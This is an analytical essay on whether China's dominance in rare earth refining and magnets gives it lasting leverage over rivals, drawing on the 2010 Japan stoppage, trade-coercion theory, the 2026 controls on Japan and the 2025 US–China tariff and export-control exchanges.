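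Chinese writers tend to value the dependence that Americans fear. In April 2020 Xi Jinping told a Party commission that China must "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" (Xi (2020), in *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*). In the Chinese text, this dependence is meant to deter foreigners from cutting off supply to China, and the official English version carried by China Daily (2021) agrees. The translation quoted here mistakenly describes deterrence based on cutting off supply to foreigners. Xi's examples were high-speed rail, power equipment, new energy and communications equipment, not minerals. He wanted foreign dependence as a deterrent, which is different from a plan to slow a rival's growth.

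*Modeling the Path of Structural Strategic Deterrence* (Meng, 2025) proposes holding the United States back by cutting off its supply of rare earths. The paper, written to assist Chinese policymakers, simulates a ten-year ban on rare earth exports to the United States. It forecasts a "technological disconnect" in the American arms industry in years three to five and a general lag in military capability in years eight to twelve. The forecast is weak evidence because it depends on functions Meng chose for how quickly weapons degrade without supply. Meng also expects the United States to need five to ten years to build its own refining, so new plants could be running before much of the predicted lag appears.

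Other Chinese writers treat the leverage mainly as a bargaining tool. Zhang (2025), in *Rare earths are China's Trump card*, attributes China's strength to its capacity to refine and produce at scale, which took a long time to build and will not erode easily. Zhang writes that the United States responded to the 2025 controls by lowering tariffs, relaxing export controls on AI chips and softening visa restrictions for Chinese students. The economist Yao Yang suggests easing rare earth exports for civilian use in return for looser American chip controls (Sinification's *Yao Yang on China's Leverage in the US Trade War (Part 3)*). These concessions and proposals are good evidence that the threat of a cut-off has bargaining value. They are weaker evidence of what a long cut-off would achieve, since a government may give way just to avoid a few months of idle factories.

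### The argument step by step

The argument begins with how little the materials cost. Suppose a $40,000 electric car contains $150 worth of magnets. If the price of magnets doubles, the increase is less than 0.4% of the car's price. If the magnets do not arrive, the manufacturer cannot finish the car and loses the whole sale. According to Contrary Research's *Restoring American Rare Earth Independence*, 95% of electric cars in 2025 had motors with NdFeB magnets. China could therefore give up a small amount of revenue and cause its customers to lose a great deal of output, as the magnet shortage of 2025 briefly showed.

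Low prices also discourage new producers. The American policy writer Dean Ball doubts that the leverage will last but accepts this part of the argument. In Hyperdimensional's *Tough Rocks*, he calls the industry's economics "positively brutal", partly because prices swing widely and partly because China floods the market to deter foreign competitors. A company that borrows to build a refinery may be unable to repay its loans if prices fall.

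New mines do little to reduce dependence on China, because other countries' share of production shrinks at each stage, from about 40% of mining to about 15% of refining and 6% of sintered magnets. If those countries doubled only their mining, they would have to send most of the extra ore to China, and magnet production outside China would not grow. Doubling magnet production instead would leave the new plants competing for the same small supply of refined metal.

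Heavy rare earths are harder still to replace. ChinaTalk's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold* puts China's share of their production at 99%. That figure must refer to refining, since Myanmar mines much of the ore. ChinaTalk argues that even if MP Materials builds an American supply chain for NdPr magnets, the United States will still rely on China for the heavy elements. The East Asian Institute (2025) in Singapore also expects China's "near-monopoly chokehold" to persist, because American, Japanese and Australian efforts to diversify are "entirely concentrated in light rare earths". "Entirely" is too strong, since the Australian company Lynas began separating small amounts of dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025.

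China can also protect its position by denying rivals the means to copy it. The 2023 technology ban does this, and so would the October 2025 controls on equipment and technical help if MOFCOM revived them. The political scientist Henry Farrell reads the equipment restrictions as an attempt to keep the chokepoint for as long as possible, and he expects the bureaucracy behind the rules to survive even if Beijing withdraws them. A foreign refiner without Chinese equipment or engineers has to pay more and learn by trial and error, so these controls could prolong the period in which cutting off supplies is effective.

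The argument's last step is that even a short delay matters in a race. Casado and Neuberger (2025), in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, expect robots to improve in a loop in which working robots produce data, developers use it to train better robots, and customers then buy more of them. They warn that this compounding could make China's lead "virtually insurmountable". If they are right, an American company that lacked motors for a year would lose a year of training data as well as a year of sales. In a takeoff, the gap in the number of machines could also widen quickly.

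Casado and Neuberger write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in American technology, so they have an interest in raising the alarm. The feedback loop they describe depends on data from working robots being hard to replace with simulation or with data from other countries. If developers can train good robots without a large fleet, a country delayed by a shortage of parts loses output but can catch up once it has them.

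### Hirschman on trade as power

The idea that trade gives one country power over another goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, who published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945. He distinguished two ways trade adds to national power. The supply effect is that a country obtains goods that make it stronger, such as fuel or metals for its army. The influence effect is that it gains power over partners who would suffer if it stopped trading with them. Eichengreen, an economic historian, describes how a dominant state can arrange its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself.

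In Hirschman's account, a country's influence over a trading partner depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it. The price of the goods is a poor guide to either. The world market for separated rare earths is worth less than 0.2% of China's goods exports, which were roughly $3.6 trillion in 2024. China could lose all its rare earth sales to one country with little effect on its total exports, while manufacturers there might need years to find another supplier.

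Recent research gives the theory some support. The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang developed a way to measure how much power a country can gain by threatening to disrupt trade, and used it to test Hirschman's predictions. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). This result covers trade as a whole, so it does not show how long leverage over any one material would last. Hirschman later came to doubt that such power is stable. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he criticised his younger self for describing the imbalance without asking whether it pushes the weaker country to escape it.

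### The chokepoint effect

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, examine whole networks rather than the pairs of countries Hirschman studied. They argue that networks tend to become centralised as they grow, because newcomers connect to the hubs that already have the most connections, and those hubs gain further from scale and experience. Companies build the hubs for profit, but a government with authority over one can use it in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which they call the "panopticon effect". It can also cut a rival off from the hub or penalise others for using it, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

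A government needs three things for the chokepoint effect:

- The network must have one or a few hubs that users cannot easily bypass.
- The government must have physical or legal authority over them.
- It must have laws and agencies that can order a hub to refuse a customer.

Farrell and Newman illustrate the conditions with two American cases. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, served some 11,000 institutions by 2016, and its only real competitors had disappeared. The United States and Europe together had the authority and the legal tools to cut off a country's banks from it. The United States also had authority over central parts of the internet and used it to gather intelligence. But it lacked the institutions to make internet companies exclude other countries, so it could use the panopticon effect there but not the chokepoint effect.

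Chinese refining meets the conditions on authority and institutions. The refineries are in China, which gives the state authority over them, but the institutions are newer. Farrell recalls that when exports to Japan stalled in 2010, China used informal blockages so vague that some observers doubted there was any restriction. The licensing system now gives China formal legal tools, and the customer details in licence applications also provide a panopticon effect.

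Whether refining has hubs that users cannot bypass depends on the material. Farrell and Newman say their theory is unlikely to apply to commodities with many suppliers, and cite oil as a market without a single point of control. Low-purity gallium and heavy rare earths are very different from oil, because almost all of their supply comes from China. Refined NdPr is slowly moving towards a market with many suppliers as output outside China grows.

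Refining also lacks the network effect that keeps banks on SWIFT. A bank gains little by leaving SWIFT unless the banks it deals with leave too, but a motor manufacturer can switch to an Australian refiner without waiting for anyone else. The manufacturer can also stockpile magnets, which a bank cannot do with payment messages. Scale and experience still protect Chinese refiners, but governments can offset both advantages with subsidies. The theory therefore explains the immediate harm from a cut-off better than it explains harm lasting many years.

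### A shortage without a cut-off

Red Line, a research project on geopolitics and AI, argues that the bigger threat to the United States is that China will use the materials itself. Its demand for rare earths in electric cars and robots is rising faster than its refining capacity, so the surplus left for export would shrink whatever Beijing intended. Red Line describes three scenarios:

| Scenario | Annual growth of Chinese demand | Export controls | Refining in the US and allied countries | Outcome |
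|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorptive China | 10–12% | Tight | Lags far behind | Shrinking exports and price spikes |
| Managed competition | 5–10% | Moderate | Grows half as fast as Chinese demand | Repeated negotiations, with selective quotas or discounts |
| Overbuild | 5% or less | Low | Keeps pace with Chinese demand | Temporary glut, with China still dominant |

How long China keeps an export surplus depends heavily on how fast its domestic demand grows. Suppose China refines 100 units a year and uses 60 of them at home, and its output grows by 5% a year. If domestic demand grows by 11% a year, the surplus falls from 40 units to about 26 after five years and disappears after nine. If demand grows by 7.5%, the surplus stays near 40 units for a decade and lasts about 22 years. If demand grows by 5%, the surplus also grows by 5% a year.

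Contrary Research cites a forecast that world demand for magnet rare earths will triple from 59,000 tonnes in 2022 to 176,000 in 2035, or nearly 9% a year. If Chinese demand grew at the same rate, it would fall in the upper part of Red Line's middle scenario. Analysts who spoke to S&P Global expect a shortfall in the near term and overcapacity in the 2030s, so the market would start close to Red Line's first scenario and end closer to its third. Industry executives disputed the forecast of overcapacity.

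Growing Chinese demand alone would probably not cause a lasting shortage, because Beijing could raise its production quotas and high prices would help foreign refineries compete. Red Line's worst case also includes tight export controls, so it involves some coercion. The argument is more convincing about where dependence would shift. If Chinese companies turn more of the magnets into motors and robots, other countries could still buy the finished machines, but their own robot makers would have trouble buying parts.

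### What the view has to assume

For a cut-off to hold a rival back for years, five things would have to be true:

1. **Manufacturers cannot do without the materials.** Losing a small input must stop a large amount of production. The harm would be much smaller if they could redesign motors, use weaker magnets or save scarce supplies for their most valuable products.
2. **The cut-off reaches its target.** China must be able to stop resale through other countries, and the rival's stockpiles must run out before new supply arrives.
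3. **Replacement is slow.** Equipment controls, low prices and lack of experience must keep foreign refineries and magnet plants small for years, even with generous subsidies and without the usual concern for cost.
4. **Beijing is willing to persist.** It must accept retaliation and the loss of customers. Xing and Hu (2026), in *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage*, find that it has so far adjusted the flow of exports and avoided irreversible steps, and Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025) suggests that China may favour only temporary restrictions.
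5. **A delay has lasting effects.** The country that falls behind must be unable to catch up when supply returns, because its rival has gained data, customers or productive capacity in the meantime.

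## The view that the leverage weakens once it is used

Critics of the idea that a cut-off could work for years mostly dispute that replacement would be slow. They accept that a cut-off would hurt at first, but expect the harm to shrink within a few years because customers who fear losing Chinese supply pay other producers to replace it and redesign their products to need less.

Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional in October 2025, days after China announced its extraterritorial rule, that China "will not long leverage this weakness against us". He reasons that "supply is elastic", so a sudden rush of buyers looking for non-Chinese material brings out new production faster than officials expect. He compares rare earths with face masks, which were scarce at the start of the COVID pandemic and plentiful some months later, but concedes that the case of rare earths is more complex. A separation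 plant takes far longer to build and tune than a line for sewing masks. Ball also wants government loans and price floors, and suspects that China will enforce its rules selectively to blunt the response.

In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, the political scientist Eugene Gholz analysed the vulnerabilities that China's near-monopoly creates for world trade. In later work, Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes traced what happened to Japanese companies when China stopped shipments in 2010. They chose the episode as close to a best case for sanctions, since China dominated production and Japan seemed badly exposed, but they concluded that Japan had adjusted well enough to avoid most of the harm. In their account, the harm a sanction does depends on how concentrated the buyers are and how easily they can change what they use, as well as on how concentrated the sellers are, so China's market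 share alone is not enough to estimate it.

### How a threat pays for alternatives

Suppose a refiner outside China can produce NdPr for $80 a kilogram, while Chinese refiners sell it for $60. Nobody will build the plant if they expect China to keep supplying it. Now suppose a cut-off would push the price outside China to $200. The plant loses $20 a kilogram in a normal year and gains $120 in a cut-off year, so it breaks even if China cuts off supply one year in seven. Once China has done so and buyers put the risk at one year in five, the plant is worth building, even if trade has since returned to normal.

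A cut-off also gives manufacturers a reason to use less of the restricted material. A motor company might not bother to redesign a magnet to save a few dollars' worth of dysprosium, but it might do so to avoid a month without production. The company keeps the new design after the crisis, so the next cut-off stops less of its output.

The argument's main weakness is that the refiner in this example has to survive an average of six loss-making years for each good one, and lenders may not wait that long. Manufacturers that use less material also reduce China's leverage, but they can partly offset the new refiner's contribution, because they lower the price it depends on and make the loss-making years harder to survive.

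### The 2010 dispute with Japan

China was already restricting rare earth exports before the dispute began. In July 2010 it cut the export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. That brought the full-year quota to about 30,000 tonnes, some 40% less than in 2009. Japan bought over half of China's rare earth exports.

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain. About two weeks later, Japanese companies could not get rare earths out of Chinese ports. One manufacturing executive in China said customs officers had given an order to "stop exports until the 29th", according to ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*. Japan released the captain without charge within days of the first press reports of an embargo, but shipments did not resume.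 Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010) relayed a report in mid-October that Hitachi, Sony and other companies had received nothing for three weeks. The stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), an article from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri).

Chinese officials denied throughout that they had restricted trade, and some scholars doubt there was an embargo. The political scientist Iain Johnston found no obvious pattern in Japanese customs data, which should have shown a general drop if China had stopped all shipments. Ifri noted during the dispute that exporters had nearly used up the annual quota, so deliveries might have fallen anyway.

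The evidence for a deliberate stoppage is stronger. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) describes a Japanese government survey of 152 companies in October. Of the 66 that replied, 31 traded in rare earths, and all 31 reported trouble. About a quarter faced new paperwork that they could not complete, 35% said Chinese customs had refused their export licences, and 45% had goods held in the bonded area. These companies had an interest in complaining, but Australian and Canadian firms also confirmed that shipments had stopped. An exhausted quota would not explain an order to wait until the 29th, since a quota does not refill at the end of September. The customs data are also a weak test, because the trade is so small that one ship with a part-cargo of smuggled material could hide a large drop. Officials probably stopped the shipments informally, but it is unclear who gave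 the order.

The stoppage achieved little as a bargaining tool. It may have hastened the captain's release, but China made no progress on its claim to the islands. Japan bought most of them from their private owner in 2012, and China did not repeat the stoppage during the larger dispute over that purchase.

### The price spike, the WTO case and two mining companies

Rare earth prices rose in every importing country because the export quotas applied to all of them. Between 2009 and the peak in the second half of 2011, terbium and europium prices rose about tenfold and cerium prices about 45-fold, according to Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. Cerium, one of the cheapest rare earths, probably rose most because the quotas were set by weight, so exporters had a reason to fill them with more valuable elements.

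Fear added to the shortage because companies with stockpiles would not sell them in case they could not buy more. The Japanese company Santoku had stored a year's supply of magnet grinding waste for recycling, and its customers asked it to build up a second year's supply instead of using the first.

Demand then fell. The Cato Institute's *Global Industry Will Outmaneuver China's Rare Earth Export Controls* summarises Marian Tupy's argument that, before much new supply had arrived, oil refineries switched catalysts, magnet makers used less material and exporters regularly evaded the quotas. Tupy adds that new mines cut China's share from over 90% to about 70% by 2014. That figure can only describe mining, since China still refined over 90% of rare earths in 2023.

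The United States challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization in March 2012, and Japan, the European Union and Canada joined the case. China argued that it was conserving an exhaustible resource. The panel found in 2014 that the quotas served industrial policy, and China abolished them the next year. By then prices had been falling for more than three years, so the ruling cannot explain the first part of the collapse. But it gave importers full access to cheap Chinese material again, which hurt companies that had borrowed money to compete with it.

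Molycorp, the American company hurt most, had raised money to reopen the Mountain Pass mine while prices were high. It ran the mine below its planned capacity and went bankrupt in 2015. MP Materials restarted production in 2018, with the Chinese miner Shenghe as a minority shareholder. The United States still had no refinery, so for years MP Materials sent its concentrate to China for separation. The crisis had not reduced American dependence as it should have.

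Lynas also nearly failed. In 2011 the Japanese state agency JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz agreed to provide $250 million in loans and equity in return for long-term supply. Lynas began producing light rare earth oxides in Malaysia in 2013, when prices were already well below their peak. Its Japanese lenders later postponed repayments and lowered the interest rate, and the company survived to become the largest refiner outside China. Molycorp had no such lender. These are only two companies, and they also differed in their ore and technical problems, but the comparison suggests that new supply lasted where a government was willing to support it through years of low prices.

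### How far Japan reduced its dependence

Japan put more effort into using less rare earth material than into finding new mines. On 1 October 2010, while the stoppage continued, the economy ministry invited companies to apply for subsidies worth about 42 billion yen ($513 million), aiming to cut reliance on China by a third. According to Vekasi, 160 projects qualified. Of these, 65 aimed to reduce or replace rare earths, 62 concerned recycling, 26 were for experiments and assessing facilities, and only seven sought new sources of supply. Diplomats meanwhile pursued agreements in Kazakhstan, Mongolia, India and Vietnam.

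The IEA credits these policies with cutting Japan's total demand for rare earths to 30% below its 2010 level. Vekasi found that China supplied over 90% of Japan's imports by weight before the dispute and about 60% in early 2018. Later estimates are similar or a little higher. CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* gives 63% for rare earth metals in 2024, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, gives 60–70% for rare earths in general. Together, these figures imply that for every 90 tonnes Japan bought from China in 2010, it needed only about 45 by the mid-2020s.

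Some of this reduction is less useful than it looks. Vietnam is Japan's second source, but part of what it sells comes from Chinese mines. LED lamps would have replaced fluorescent lamps, which use yttrium and europium, even without a dispute. Japanese manufacturers also moved some magnet production to China, and a company that imports finished magnets no longer counts as a buyer of rare earths. RSIS reports that Japan still relied almost entirely on China for heavy rare earths.

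Vekasi also tested whether Japan was reacting to the stoppage or just to high prices by comparing it with the United States. Both countries faced the same quotas and much the same prices, but only Japan had its shipments stopped. On an index of how evenly a country spreads its imports among suppliers, where 0 means complete reliance on one supplier, both stood at about 0.2 before 2010. By 2014 Japan had reached about 0.6, while the United States had fallen back to about 0.4. In a statistical model of monthly trade from 2005 to 2014, quotas and prices could not account for all of Japan's change. Japan also had a larger industry to protect, so the stoppage may not explain the whole difference between the two countries. Still, the comparison supports the claim that expected risk drives adjustment, and this claim explains why adjustment fades in countries that stop feeling threatened.

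### How the restrictions redirected innovation

Alfaro and colleagues measured the response of rare-earth users across the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018. They first scored how exposed each manufacturing industry was to the restrictions:

exposure = sum over elements of (amount needed × difficulty of replacement)

The amount includes what an industry's suppliers use. The difficulty of substitution runs from 0, for an element with perfect substitutes, to 100, for one with none. An industry that needs dysprosium for motors that run hot therefore scores higher than one that uses the same value of lanthanum in batteries, since lithium-ion designs can replace those batteries.

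The researchers then collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths and used a language model to pick out those that make better use of the elements or replace them. They compared how the number of these patents changed after 2010 in more and less exposed industries within the same region. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. In China, where rare earths remained plentiful, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

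Outside China, annual export growth in industries one standard deviation more exposed also rose by 0.35 percentage points relative to other industries, which adds up to exports nearly 3% higher over eight years. The effect was strongest in Japan and Europe and was not significant in the United States. These results compare industries within the same country, so they do not show whether the restrictions made any country richer.

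The spread of electric cars and wind turbines in these years could have produced a similar pattern, so Alfaro and colleagues controlled for subsidies, foreign demand and each industry's total patents, and compared industries with their counterparts in China. The surge in patents also disappeared after China lifted its restrictions in 2015, while the growth of electric cars continued, which suggests that the restrictions caused the surge.

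Their explanation rests on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily production can replace one input with others. With technology fixed, an industry's spending on rare earths relative to labour moves in proportion to:

(price of rare earths / wage)^(1 − elasticity)

When rare earths become more expensive, the industries that find them hardest to replace have the most reason to invent ways to use less of them. The estimated elasticity of substitution for transport equipment is 0.77, so if the price of rare earths triples, relative spending on them rises by about 28% and a company gains more than before from such inventions. For textiles the estimate is 1.39, so the same price rise reduces relative spending by about 35% and weakens the incentive.

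Alfaro and colleagues built a trade model on these estimates, treating the restrictions as an export tax that tripled the price of rare earths abroad. In the model, GDP outside China fell by 0.013% to 0.029%, depending on the region. With technology held fixed, it fell by 0.041% to 0.076%, so innovation prevented roughly two-thirds of the loss.

These numbers are a poor guide to the effects of a complete cut-off. In the model, every manufacturer can still buy rare earths at a higher price, whereas a manufacturer refused a licence may get none. The elasticities are also averages over whole industries, in which customers can choose a petrol car over an electric one. A factory that has no magnets for the motors on its assembly line has far fewer options, and a patent filed two years later comes too late to relieve its immediate shortage.

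### Why China's position grew stronger anyway

China's leverage in magnets was much stronger in 2025 than in 2010, when it should have been weaker if each use reduced the effect of the next. Its share of world production had nearly doubled since 2005, and its controls in April 2025 stopped production at car factories on several continents. China had also become more willing to act. During the trade war of 2019–2020 it threatened rare earth controls but never introduced them, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold* points out.

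The market did adjust after 2010, but much of the adjustment came from users. Motor and catalyst makers learned to use less rare earth material per unit, prices fell, and cheap magnets then helped to sell millions of electric cars, which raised total demand again. Refiners and magnet makers outside China had to compete at those low prices. Ball attributes the prices to deliberate flooding of the market, but overcapacity and illegal mining could produce the same prices without a plan, and could bankrupt refiners just the same.

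Emily Kilcrease, a former American trade official, reaches the opposite conclusion from Tupy. In an interview for Roytburg's *How America fell behind in the rare-earth race* (2025), she said private companies would not secure the supply the United States needs, because China dominates the market and they cannot compete on price alone. Ball would largely agree, since the price floors in Ball's plan are meant to protect refiners from falling prices. They differ mainly over whether governments will keep paying once the shortage is over.

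### Japan's second test, in 2026

China's controls on Japan since January 2026 have tested Japan's 15 years of preparation. In the first half of the year, Japan's imports of dysprosium raw material fell by 82% to 13 tonnes and those of yttrium by 74%, according to Japanese customs data in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). By October, Japanese officials were warning that the country could run out of yttrium within months and asking Washington to press China to relax its restrictions (Stenlund, 2026, *Japan är nära att få slut på viktig metall*).

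The Chinese edition of Global Times, citing Japanese press coverage, reported that the price of yttrium in Europe passed $1,000 a kilogram in September 2026, about 174 times its level at the end of 2024, while the price in China was less than 1% of that. This gap is a strong incentive to produce yttrium outside China, yet Japan was still short after nine months, so supply did not respond much to the price over that period. Japan's investment in Lynas had mostly secured light rare earths, which left it exposed to a cut in heavy ones such as yttrium.

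By contrast, Global Trade Alert found that Chinese shipments of finished magnets to Japan ran 50% above their four-year average after the trade truce of late 2025, although in October 2026 they were below the previous year's level. The Japanese economist Yoshikiyo Shimamine suspects that China deliberately keeps some products flowing to deepen Japan's dependence. If so, this is the selective enforcement that Ball predicted. Japanese motor makers that can still buy Chinese magnets have little reason to pay more for Japanese ones, and Japanese magnet makers that cannot get dysprosium lose their customers.

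Japan has responded much as it did in 2010, but with more money. The government will pay at least half the cost of two new refining facilities, including one by the chemical company Shin-Etsu that will cost at least 35 billion yen. The economy ministry has requested 529 billion yen for critical minerals in the next financial year, over five times the total in its two previous budgets. Japan also plans a full-scale test in February 2027 of mining rare earth mud from 6 kilometres underwater in the Pacific, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to test rare earth mining 6km underwater in February 2027* (2026).

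### What would have to differ this time

Governments would have to keep supporting the new investment after China relaxes its controls for it to last. Industry experts in S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) warn that easier Chinese exports could threaten billions of dollars of American public money in projects outside China. A price floor removes much of this danger if it runs for long enough. Customers would also have to pay more for secure supply in years when they do not seem to need it. Missile makers may do so, but makers of cheap consumer goods probably will not.

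The money would also have to reach the stages that investors neglected after 2010. Another mine for light rare earths would not ease the shortage of yttrium and dysprosium, and a refinery without magnet makers nearby would have to sell its metal to China. IFP (2025), an American think tank, notes that the 2010 dispute was over materials, whereas China's newer controls also cover tools and know-how. Some of these controls are now suspended.

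China cannot easily use low prices to ruin foreign refiners while withholding material from foreign manufacturers in the same market. A cut-off raises prices outside China and shields foreign refiners from Chinese competition for as long as it lasts. The collapse after 2011 therefore shows how China can recover its leverage between disputes, but it is poor evidence that replacements would fail during a long cut-off.

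Xing and Hu think Beijing limits its use of controls because it understands that overuse would erode its leverage in the long run. That restraint makes sense if Beijing expects many more disputes. If it believed that one race would settle its position for good, it would have much less reason to save its leverage, and its rival would have only the years of that race to adjust.

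## The view that rival chokepoints limit its use

The United States and its allies could respond to a cut-off of minerals or magnets by withholding chipmaking tools, advanced AI chips, chip design software and aircraft engines, which China cannot yet fully replace. Some analysts therefore think that China's leverage is real but lies mainly in threatening a cut-off to deter new American restrictions or negotiate lower tariffs, because a long cut-off would do China too much harm.

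### Mutual dependence as deterrence

Several proponents of this view borrow terms from nuclear strategy. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* attributes the current calm to "mutually assured supply chain disruption". Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit* uses the term "Mutually Assured Economic Destruction", and argues that it now does more than nuclear weapons to regulate everyday competition between the two countries. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, is more cautious. He calls the truce "no more than a gentleman's handshake" and says it lasts because both leaders accept the limits interdependence puts on them (Hvylya's *Brookings expert reveals why Trump's trade truce with Xi hangs*).

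Asialink's *Managing Sino-American interdependence* makes the same comparison but concedes that a misjudgment over trade would do far less damage than one over nuclear weapons. Trade threats are also easier to use on a small scale. A ministry can delay licences for a few weeks and watch how the other side reacts. Mutual dependence might therefore prevent a full cut-off but leave room for many smaller acts of pressure.

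The table lists the main inputs that the United States and its allies could withhold. The timings are rough.

| Input | Main suppliers | How soon a cut-off would hurt China |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials and Lam Research (US) | Months to years, as plants run short of spare parts and new ones cannot open |
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia (US), which has most of its chips made in Taiwan | Years, because installed chips keep working |
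| Chip design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Months, as updates and support stop |
| Engines for the C919 airliner | CFM, a joint venture of GE Aerospace (US) and Safran (France) | Months, once the manufacturer has used up its stock |
| Ethane, a gas used to make plastics | US gas companies | Weeks, for plants that cannot switch to another raw material |

Washington cannot withhold all of these alone. It needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their toolmakers, or it has to claim authority over foreign goods that contain American technology. It has also used part of this leverage already by blocking exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, as Ganglani (2026) recounts in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*. China has less to fear from restrictions already in force, although Washington can still threaten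 to tighten or offer to relax them.

### What a threat is worth

A simple measure of a threat's value to the country making it is:

value = chance that the sender acts × (harm to the target − harm to the sender)

In a hypothetical example, a cut-off might cost the United States $100 billion and China $2 billion in lost sales. If China is 80% likely to act, the threat is worth about $78 billion, which is 80% of the difference. If the United States can reply by withholding goods worth $60 billion to China, the value falls to about $30 billion. Beijing would then also be less likely to act, and if the chance fell to 30%, the threat would be worth only about $11 billion.

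*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) gives a formal version of this argument, defining power as the ability to make a foreign government or company do something it would otherwise avoid. The target complies only if it expects complying to hurt it less than refusing, a condition economists call the participation constraint. The expected harm from refusing therefore limits what the sender of the threat can demand. The sender's own losses do not directly change this limit, but they make the threat less credible. A sender may still carry out a threat at a loss, because backing down would make other countries take its next threat less seriously.

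For a complete cut-off of some of a country's inputs, they calculate the target's loss as:

loss = β / (σ − 1) × ln(1 / (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the goods the sender can withhold, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between inputs. β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how output responds when a producer increases all its inputs together. The loss is the fall in the logarithm of the target's consumption. If β is 0.9 and these goods make up 10% of spending, consumption falls by about 2% when σ is 5 and about 17% when σ is 1.5.

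Rare earths make up a far smaller share of spending. With a share of 0.1%, the loss is about 0.2% when σ is 1.5 and about 9% when σ is 1.01. If σ is 1 or lower, production stops. The harm from losing a cheap input thus depends almost entirely on how hard it is to replace. The model uses one elasticity for every input, so it cannot give a realistic figure for magnets alone.

The formula also helps to explain why leverage rises steeply as a country approaches total control. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) that a target has almost no alternatives when its rival controls 95% of an input, but meaningful ones at 85%. For a single material, the logarithm in the formula is about 1.4 at a share of 75%, 1.9 at 85% and 3.0 at 95%, so going from 85% to 95% adds about twice as much as going from 75% to 85%.

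China's share of magnet rare earth refining recently fell to about 85%, which should already have weakened its leverage over refined metal. However, the refineries outside China have existing customers. They could supply one country that outbid the others, but not every importer if China stopped exports worldwide. Buyers of sintered magnets and low-purity gallium have much less choice, because China's shares of those are larger.

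A country can also link several economic relationships in a joint threat, so that a target that refuses one demand loses all of them. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) treat this coordination as the main source of a dominant country's power, and name rare earths among the inputs suited to it. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, they estimate that American power rests on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. Washington could therefore answer a mineral cut-off by restricting access to dollar payments as well as chips, but that would also hurt the many American companies that trade with China.

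These models mostly describe a dominant country that threatens weaker ones. Clayton and colleagues list contests between several dominant countries as an open question, so their theory explains each side's threats better than it predicts the outcome. Their theory also largely leaves out national pride. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) accounts for it by giving the defending country a political advantage that grows with the strength of its norm against yielding to coercion.

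### Tariffs, licences and the first American reply

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on almost every trading partner, including an extra 34% on China. Two days later, China matched the 34% and introduced its licences for seven rare earths. Further increases took the new American tariffs to 145% and China's to 125%. In Geneva on 12 May, the two governments each agreed to cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days, and China agreed to suspend the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

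China's rare earth controls, which some Chinese commentators credit with these tariff cuts, probably helped. But tariffs above 100% were already stopping much of the trade between the two countries, and American importers and investors wanted them lowered anyway. Washington expected the agreement to let rare earths flow freely again, but Beijing kept the licensing system and approved applications slowly.

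In late May, the United States used its own chokepoints to press China to release the magnets. It restricted sales of chip design software to China, suspended licences for engine parts for China's C919 airliner, and required licences for ethane exports. At talks in London on 9 and 10 June, China agreed to approve export applications that met its rules, and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions, which it had done by early July.

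This exchange is the best evidence that American counter-controls work. Magnet shipments recovered over the summer, although complaints from European customers also gave China a reason to speed up approvals. The terms still favoured Beijing, since the United States gave up all three restrictions while China kept its licensing system. Washington also showed it would trade away export controls, which officials had long presented as security measures outside any trade deal. In July it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits, and the commerce secretary linked this to the agreement on magnets.

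The American restrictions were also expensive for the companies concerned. China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's in 2024, and American ethane exporters had few other large buyers. By contrast, in Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching*, the economist Gerard DiPippo describes rare earths as a uniquely low-cost weapon for Beijing, unlike batteries, where it has far more at stake.

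### The subsidiaries rule and the Busan agreement

The US and China extended their tariff truce in August, but neither had promised to stop adding export controls. In late September, the US Commerce Department expanded its trade blacklist to cover any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule closed a loophole that had let listed firms buy American goods through subsidiaries, and Washington attached no public demand to it.

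China's April licences had therefore failed to deter a new American restriction. Ten days later, China announced its October package, including the extraterritorial rule. In response, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and controls on critical software from 1 November. The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and withdrew most of these measures before they did much damage.

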